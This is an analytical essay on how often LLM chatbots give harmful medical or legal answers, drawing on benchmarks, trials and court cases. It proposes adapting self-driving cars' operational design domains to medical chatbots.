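With H at 9B, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5 if A, the harm from abstaining, is 4B. If A is larger than H, the threshold is below zero and any plausible answer is better than none. Cardiac arrest comes close to this case. If a bystander asks how hard to push on someone's chest, a slightly wrong depth is better than a refusal, because imperfect compressions are much better than none. OpenAI's general ranking, which Kalai and colleagues quote, places abstaining above a wrong answer, but in such an emergency that order can reverse.

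How much harm a refusal does depends on what the user does next. If an ambulance dispatcher is already on the line, a refusal does almost no harm. If not, a refusal that tells the bystander to call one does less harm than a bare "I can't help with that". The maker can therefore partly control this harm, and a system that quickly passes hard questions to a nurse can use a much higher threshold for answering than one that leaves the user without help.

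### Small error rates in long documents

Most medical text contains many statements, and a reader may act on any of them. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-statement document contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

So about 18% of the documents contain an error. With 100 statements per document, 63% do. For 99% of 20-statement documents to be free of errors, the error rate per statement would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted makers to define an acceptable level of hallucination before approval and monitor it afterwards. Such a limit would be of little use unless it specified whether it was a percentage of statements or of documents.

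Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads the patient's diagnosis at the start of a letter may also get the treatment and follow-up wrong. Clustering leaves the total number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer documents. At a 1% error rate, 100 documents of 20 statements contain 20 errors on average. Those errors could affect as many as 20 documents, if each falls in a different one, or as few as one, if every statement in it is wrong. Errors in groups of four would affect five documents. Independence is close to the worst case for the share of documents affected. In the CREOLA experiments, doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes. Independent errors would have affected about 35% of the notes, and errors in groups of three about 14%.

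Fewer documents with errors are not always better for patients if each contains more errors. A letter with four errors may be easier to spot than four letters with one each, and a doctor who finds the first error will probably look for more. But the patient who receives that letter is in much greater danger, and similar patients may keep receiving letters like it. If a model is weak on rare drug combinations, its errors will mostly affect people who take them, and an average error rate across all patients will not show this.

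Errors can also cluster across users. A thousand pharmacists with imperfect memories will make different mistakes, which a colleague can often correct. If they all consult one model that has learned a dose incorrectly, many may get the same wrong answer on the same day, and asking a colleague who uses the same model will not help.

### Who catches the error and who pays

Brainstorming can bear a lot of error. Someone who asks for 30 bakery names expects to throw most of them away, and rejecting a bad one takes a few seconds of reading, so H is tiny and the threshold is near zero. Both rise if the chatbot adds that nobody has registered one of the names as a trademark. The baker can't judge that claim by reading it, and may find out it is false only after paying for the sign. Some sentences in a conversation can therefore bear much less error than others.

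Customer service has fewer safeguards because customers are asking about something they do not know. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known example. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights, and the airline then refused him a partial refund.

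Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's own reply. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the false statement may not have come from an LLM. The ruling is relevant here because it made the airline pay for the error.

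Suppose a right answer saves a customer C$10 of time on the phone and a wrong one costs the customer C$650. The threshold for answering is then 650/660, or about 98.5%. But if the airline can leave the loss with the customer, a wrong answer costs the airline very little, so it has no strong reason to make its chatbot abstain. By making the airline pay, the tribunal brought the airline's threshold closer to the customer's.

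Lawyers can check an invented citation more easily than most errors, because court records show whether the case exists. Even so, the number of these errors in court is growing quickly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

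These counts include only the errors that somebody caught, and no one can turn them into an error rate without knowing how many filings involve AI. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers know how, but many evidently don't do it. Even specialised legal research tools hallucinate, so their output also needs checking.

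A judge or the opposing side usually catches the error, and the consequences affect several people. Entries in Charlotin's database from April and May 2026 show many self-represented litigants receiving only a warning, while American lawyers faced penalties from $1,000 to $17,200. Some courts struck out the whole brief, which can hurt a client who never saw it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court ordering an Alabama lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it had spent on his fabrications.

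Courts have a good system for undoing mistakes, even when the usual checks fail. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back; Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as responsible for the hallucinated material in that case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider having software look up every citation. That would catch cases that do not exist, but it would be harder to catch real cases that a filing describes wrongly, which are also common in Charlotin's database.

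A drug dosing error can resemble that last kind. The drug is real and the dose looks normal, but the instruction is wrong. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week. Taking the same dose every day can be fatal because it can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. An answer with "daily" in place of "weekly" reads just as smoothly. In a hospital, the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse each have a chance to catch the error. A patient at home with a chatbot may have nobody to catch it, and the first sign could be mouth ulcers or an infection some days later. A tribunal might award the patient damages, but it can't undo the harm to their health.

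### Sorting medical uses into tiers

Few hospitals will calculate B and H for every use of an LLM, so several groups have proposed sorting uses into tiers of risk instead. Some participants in the MHRA workshop suggested three tiers. "No-go areas" are uses where errors could have severe consequences, and an LLM may still be used there, but only with human oversight. "Caution zones" include writing and summarising clinical notes, with close supervision. "Safe zones" include administrative support, help with clinical research and "patient engagement". The regulator published the suggestion as a finding of the workshop, not as its own policy.

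*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, 2026) proposes sorting uses into four tiers by potential harm and gives many more examples. It does not calculate probabilities.

| Tier | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient education, appointment scheduling, billing queries, translation | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before content goes out |
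| Moderate | Summarising records, symptom checkers, questions about drugs | A clinician reviews and confirms each output; training and audits |
| High | Individual treatment recommendations, discharge instructions, automated replies to patients about their care plans | Formal validation, clear limits on intended use, continuous monitoring, control over model updates |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | No routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials and real-time human override |

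Both schemes are sensible as a first sort because they direct attention to the uses that need it most, and a hospital could start applying either one now. But specialists can disagree about where a task belongs. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of LLMs in the meetings where cancer specialists discuss patients, counts summarising cases as low risk, while both schemes put summaries in the middle tier. The risk may be lower because several specialists in the room could spot a mistake in the summary, but if they miss it, they will all be working from the same false information.

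Patient education about insulin is harder to classify. It seems to belong in the workshop's safe zones, as patient engagement, and Mohammad and colleagues list patient education as low risk. That seems right for a leaflet that an LLM drafts and a diabetes nurse corrects, even if it reaches thousands of people, because the nurse checks every sentence before any patient sees it. A chatbot that answers patients directly is also providing education, but it lacks the safeguard that makes the leaflet low risk, because nobody can sign off an answer that the model writes while the patient waits.

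A conversation that starts with education can also move from the lowest tier of the four-tier scheme to the highest in three questions, all on the same subject and in the same chat. A patient might ask what insulin does, then whether two brands are interchangeable, and then how many units to take before dinner. The first question is low risk, and the second is moderate because it is about drugs. The third is high risk because it asks for an individual treatment recommendation, and if the patient injects the dose the chatbot gives without checking it, the chatbot is close to prescribing autonomously. The right dose depends on the patient's insulin sensitivity, the meal and their current blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours.

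Barring a chatbot from giving personal doses would not be enough, because general answers can also cause serious harm. People with type 1 diabetes who are too ill to eat usually still need their long-acting insulin, and stopping it can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The statement "You don't need insulin on days when you aren't eating" contains no dose or personal details, but following it could put someone in intensive care.

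Both schemes therefore work better for a product with a fixed task than for a general-purpose chatbot, whose tier can change with every message. To classify such a chatbot, a hospital would have to place it in the tier of the most dangerous question it will answer, or find a way to keep it from answering that question.

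## How often general-purpose chatbots give harmful medical answers

Over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Nobody knows how many are harmed by following it. Researchers have measured how often chatbots fail on test questions, and their results range from no harmful answers to mistakes in more than half of emergencies. Much of that range arises because the studies asked different questions and defined failure differently.

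### Severe errors in specialist consultations

The most detailed measurement is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues describe it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026). They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from messages in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about a patient. They altered the details to keep the patients anonymous. Each model had to write an assessment and a management plan.

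To grade the plans, the team compiled a list of actions a doctor might take in each case, both sensible and harmful. Eight LLMs proposed 17,278 actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a particular antibiotic, and merging duplicates left 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then scored each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means taking it could, and scores of 4 to 6 mean the action is debatable. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Software based on Google's Gemini models compared each plan with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

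One patient, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, had a severe reaction five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She wanted to continue the treatment, and her doctor asked whether she could. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's example of a weaker answer, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction.

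In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026), GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of potential severe harm among general-purpose models, at 8.9% of cases, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 24.5%. Search tools built for clinicians did best, with rates as low as 2.9%. A case counted if it had even one severe error, so a plan with nine good recommendations and one missing emergency referral would count.

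Omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so most of the danger that NOHARM measured did not come from hallucination. If a fifth of each model's severe errors were wrong recommendations, harmful advice would appear in roughly 2% of GPT-5.5's cases and 5% of Llama 4 Maverick's. The figure for GPT-5.5 could be somewhat higher, because omissions made up a smaller share of the better models' errors.

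Some features of the study push the rates up. The grader often marked an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might add without prompting. The cases were also hard enough that a doctor had asked a specialist. But requiring all three physicians to agree lowers the count of severe errors, and the team added missing details to some cases, which may have made them easier. When the researchers added details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse.

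Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates describe the selected cases and should not be read as rates in practice. Klaus and MacCarthy's claim that advice from the most commonly used LLMs could cause severe harm "8.9 to 24.5% of the time" is too broad, because most people's health questions are very different from the consultations in those cases.

They also calculated that doing nothing would carry potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. An incomplete plan may be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it may not be for one who would have seen the specialist the next week.

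The models also compare fairly well with physicians. In a randomised trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The overall score rewarded plans for covering the right actions and avoiding wrong ones, and gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but the leading models alone scored higher still. Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers.

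The team tested the models in spring 2026, when Llama 4 Maverick was already about a year old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. The 8.9% figure therefore probably overstates how often the best current models would fail on these cases. The team maintains a public leaderboard, so newer models can be given the same test.

### Ordinary health questions

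News reports often say that chatbots get a fifth or a quarter of health questions seriously wrong. The "quarter" comes from a Penn State University study, which supports a weaker claim than the summary in OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* (2026). That summary gives an accuracy of about 76%, "meaning roughly one in four responses is incorrect".

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a week-long university competition in autumn 2024. The 34 participants asked four models about real or imagined health problems and submitted 212 answers. Nine physicians divided the answers between them and rated each from 0 to 5 for validity, with 3 meaning "average". The researchers counted the 76.2% of answers that scored at least 3 as accurate. The remaining quarter, each rated below average by one physician,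 may include mediocre answers as well as serious mistakes.

The physicians rated potential harm separately, with worse results. About a third of the answers scored 3 or more out of 5. But the competition offered a $1,000 prize for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, so participants had a reason to look for questions the models would answer badly. Only one physician rated each answer, so it is unknown how often another would have agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, long since replaced, wrote about two thirds of the answers. GPT-4o did better, but it wrote only 26 answers, 85% of which were rated accurate.

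The "fifth" appears to come from an audit in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025 they asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. This definition covers recommending a useless supplement as well as much more dangerous advice.

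Tiller and colleagues chose topics prone to misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they acknowledge this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. They also tested old models; PsyPost lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, from November 2022. Still, people do ask leading questions about alternative cancer treatments, and the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced far fewer, so an exam made up of closed questions would miss most of these failures.

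The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on how a study defines harm. Draelos and colleagues had four chatbots answer patients' requests for medical advice, and found 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic. The rates of unsafe answers were much lower, from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes failures by the same four chatbots, including a recommendation to give infants water, which can be dangerous for young babies, and an answer about miscarriage that left out when to seek emergency care.

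Newer chatbots can do well on a narrow, less dangerous subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* compared four of them on 11 questions about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers, all from Microsoft's Copilot or Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. ChatGPT 5.5 and the search chatbot Perplexity made no such statements. The researchers judged none of the answers potentially harmful, but 11 questions are far too few to establish that a chatbot is safe.

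Some newer models still give unreliable references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18.2% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. An invented reference makes a wrong answer look well supported and gives the reader no real source to check it against, though one about a skin condition seldom injures anyone directly.

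In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for this kind of advice. Making the service more cautious about everything would reduce the first error but increase the second, so it would have to get better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

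### Why the user's accuracy differs from the model's

A correct answer is useful only if the person asking gives the chatbot the relevant facts and then recognises and follows the right advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of five actions from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

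The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each step produced at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

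Part of the loss occurred because participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found a similar weakness. When they gave chatbots sparse early information about a patient, such as a woman of 30 with abdominal pain, the chatbots were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well with more complete information (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

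Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also lost information between the conversation and their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A chatbot that mentions the right diagnosis alongside two wrong ones may pass a test that checks whether the right one appears, without helping the user tell which one is right.

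Participants with a chatbot chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The study therefore gives no evidence that chatbots led people to worse decisions about where to seek care, but they didn't help either. Given the whole scenario, the models themselves chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of identifying a relevant condition.

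Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, a cheaper method that developers often use. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and found different scenarios difficult.

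The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. A chatbot that asked good follow-up questions would address much of the first loss. In a May 2026 example from *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT-5.5 asked for more information about a vague complaint of dizziness, but its reply also contained self-care advice and emergency warnings, so the user still had to decide which part applied.

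A newer randomised trial had a much better result, but its users were medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), half of the 68 students used an LLM. They gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know which findings matter and can recognise a good suggestion. The physicians in the NOHARM trial also benefited, though they overlooked some good advice. Neither trial shows how well a frightened person with no medical training would do with the same model.

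### A case of bromide poisoning

Linking an injury to a chatbot requires a diagnosis and, ideally, a record of the conversation. The best-known published case has a diagnosis but no such record. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

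Bromide accumulates in the body and affects the brain. The man's blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He became paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to leave the hospital, which led to an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered with treatment and went home after three weeks.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but they inferred from the timing that he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor presumably would have asked. This result makes the man's account plausible, but it cannot show what he asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning.

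The answer may not have been a hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the chatbot could have made a true statement that the man applied to his diet. In that case, the chatbot's error was leaving out a warning, which checking each sentence for truth would not have caught. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were also omissions.

### From test results to actual harm

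One injury shows that harm can happen, but not how often. The tests measured rates of potentially harmful answers without following anyone to see what happened next. Suppose that 1% of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received a dangerous answer. That would be 2.3 million people. If one in ten of them came to harm, there would be 230,000 injuries a week, and if one in 10,000 did, there would be 230. None of the studies above measured how often a dangerous answer leads to harm, which depends on whether people believe the answer, act on it and get help in time. The studies also leave out the people who sought care sooner because a chatbot told them to.

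Staged cases differ from clinical use in other ways. A participant acting out a headache is not in pain, has no reason to hide an embarrassing symptom, and loses nothing by choosing badly. Most tests also stop after one answer, whereas a patient may come back the next day with new symptoms or a test result. In practice, a doctor using a chatbot can also examine the patient and read the notes. Because of these differences, harm could be more or less common in real use than in the tests.

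Studies of actual use are scarce. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design (one that follows participants forward in time), including 84 randomised trials. The 296 include experiments with written cases, so the number that followed real patients is probably smaller.

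Published evidence also lags behind current models. On average, the newest model named in a publication was about four months old in early 2023 and about 18 months old by the second quarter of 2026. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a discontinued family, and half did not specify the version. These figures may overstate the delay, because the review groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and a paper that mentions only ChatGPT could have used a later model. But the Oxford study does show a real delay, since its conversations took place in 2024 and it appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

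Bin Tareaf and colleagues think careful research need not be so out of date. The 22 randomised trials that named a model family still in development used models about as recent as those in other kinds of study. The researchers suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the old one partway through. The results would be more current, but they would describe a changing product, and a trial would need enough patients to detect whether the new version was worse. There is hardly any careful research on guardrails, the checks around a model that block, change or flag its inputs and outputs. Only 0.71% of publications on them had a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

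## What an operational design domain specifies

The harm rates above apply only to the kinds of question the researchers asked. They would be more useful to a hospital if each chatbot had stated limits, because testers could then draw their questions from within those limits. Engineers who build self-driving cars have a similar problem. They cannot test a car on every road in every kind of weather, so they state the conditions in which it should work, test it in those conditions, and stop it from driving itself in any others.

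### Conditions, detection and fallback

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. This is the usual definition, and it comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, quotes it.

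Because the definition applies to features, one car can have several domains, such as one for motorway traffic jams and another for parking. A chatbot that both books appointments and answers questions about drugs could likewise have two.

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road safety agency, sorted the conditions into six categories:

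- physical infrastructure, such as the type of road and its surface
- operational constraints, such as speed limits and traffic
- objects on or near the road
- environmental conditions, such as weather and light
- connectivity with other vehicles and with roadside equipment
- zones, such as school areas and construction sites

The developer sets the domain, and the system should be able to tell whether it is inside it. That can be hard even for a car. Thorn and colleagues point out that rain varies from light to heavy, which makes the boundary difficult to define.

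Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The developer may have to restrict the conditions further if it can't provide enough assurance of safety within them.

How a car reaches a safe state depends on its level of automation, as defined in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016. A Level 3 car drives itself within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. If its traffic-jam feature can't handle a crash scene, it alerts that person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, such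 as parking on the shoulder, and the car may briefly leave its domain to reach it. A chatbot that advises patients at home is like a Level 4 car in that nobody is waiting to take over.

The domain is unlimited at Level 5, according to the ISO specification *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. General-purpose chatbots are the conversational equivalent of Level 5, at least in how their makers offer them.

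### How Waymo's domain grew and then shrank

Waymo, a robotaxi company, widened its domain in steps. The table compares the permit that Waymo (2018) announced for its first driverless tests, a later commercial permit described by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, and Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026).

| | First driverless tests, 2018 | Later commercial permit | Statement of August 2026 |
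|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | City streets, rural roads and highways, up to 65 mph | Public roads, up to 65 mph | All types of road, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit |
| Weather | Fog and light rain | Rain and light fog | Everything except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Area | Parts of five towns around Mountain View | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | A larger area marked on a map |

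The 2026 domain covers all hours. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its driving system should be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo can also tighten the limits temporarily for some or all of its cars, for example in certain weather. Snow has stayed outside the domain for years. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still working on snowier weather.

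Including freeways in Waymo's operational design domain did not make its cars safe on them. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it reported that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

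A stated domain is therefore a claim by the maker that evidence from the road can disprove. Stating the domain also gives a regulator something specific to change. The DMV removed freeways from the cars' domain but kept ordinary streets, and it will want proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it allows them back on freeways. A regulator that found a general-purpose chatbot dangerous for questions about insulin would first have to define which uses it wanted to stop.

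### Khlaaf's extension to AI in general

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* applied the concept of an operational design domain to AI systems of every kind. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026.

Khlaaf's argument starts from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm. Safety engineers list them and rate the severity and likelihood of each, and both ratings depend on how the system is used. Assessing a model with no stated uses would require considering the hazards of every possible use, which Khlaaf considers intractable. She objects that most assessments of algorithms measure general properties of the system instead.

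Khlaaf's main comparison is with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies "generic" vehicles for all purposes. She sees no reason to work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task before assessing it for one. A company that wanted to offer the same model for law and medicine would need a separate risk assessment for each.

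She also distinguishes safety from doing what the maker intended. A chatbot that always gives a dose when asked might meet its specification and still injure people. A list of hazards is therefore necessary even when the maker has good intentions and the model is trained to follow them.

Estimating how often a general-purpose chatbot gives dangerous medical answers is probably not quite intractable. A company with access to real conversations could take a random sample and pay doctors to grade the answers. But the estimate would go out of date as people started asking different questions, and a low average could hide a high rate among, say, patients on dialysis. A stated domain reduces both problems by limiting how much the questions and patients can vary.

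Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories, which developers can extend:

- *Application or domain* is the field of use. She lists 17, including law, finance and human health. "Human health" is far too broad for a medical product, but she expects developers to define the field to fit their own system.
- *Users and agents* are the people involved, including those who use the system, those whose data it contains and those who label its training data. The category also includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", such as correcting the system or bearing responsibility for its outputs. Khlaaf's concern is that companies often cite human involvement without explaining what the person is supposed to do.
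- *Vector* is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or the interface. A wrong dose could come from an outdated document, or from a screen that cuts off the units.
- *Protected characteristics* include age, disability, race, language and pregnancy. Khlaaf includes them because most of the harms that researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups.
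- *Assets* are things that the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power, money and staff. This category mainly brings in security risks.

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and record each hazard in a table. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns software that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data underrepresents some groups, and the trigger is using the software on someone whose skin is not white. The vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She rates the hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The developer then adds safeguards, rates the hazard again, and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf describes estimating the likelihoods as an unsolved problem for AI.

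The taxonomy works better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary. A car can check the road type and the weather to determine whether it is inside its domain, but "assets" and "training data" don't help determine whether a chatbot should answer a particular question. A medical domain therefore needs conditions that someone can check for each question, such as the patient's age or the date of a guideline.

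### Topic, purpose, training data and tests

People can easily confuse a chatbot's operating domain with its topic, its intended purpose, the range of its training data or the conditions in which its maker tested it. This could happen, for example, with a chatbot that helps hospital pharmacists with antibiotic doses.

The topic of antibiotics is easy to state, but it covers both the discovery of penicillin and the right dose of gentamicin for a premature baby, and it doesn't specify who is asking.

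An operating domain translates a chatbot's intended purpose into conditions specific enough to check. The intended purpose, which has legal force for medical devices, might be to help hospital pharmacists choose antibiotic doses for adults. That excludes babies, but it does not specify what the chatbot should do if the patient's last blood test was a week ago or if the guideline has expired.

The underlying LLM's training data covers far more than the system's purpose. It probably includes doses for children and cats, along with recommendations that doctors abandoned decades ago, and the LLM can write fluently about all of them. Some developers use software that detects when an input looks unlike the training data. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that such detection does not establish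 whether a system is inside its operating domain. A question about a child's dose may closely resemble the training data even though it is outside the domain, and a misspelled question about an adult may be flagged as unusual when it is inside.

The maker may have tested a narrower range of conditions than the domain covers. If the domain includes patients up to 100 kg but no patient in the test questions weighed more than 90 kg, a 98 kg patient is inside the domain, but there is little direct evidence to support the chatbot's answer. The maker should then test questions about heavier patients or lower the limit. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable", but it still validates the system in each new area before running cars there without drivers.

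### An operating domain for antibiotic dosing

The first step in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) is to define a product's users, disease areas and use cases, and to anticipate unintended uses. The guide is for products that are not medical devices. A dosing chatbot might count as a medical device, but it would need the same definitions either way. The following domain for the pharmacists' chatbot is illustrative, and a real hospital would need its own specialists to set the limits.

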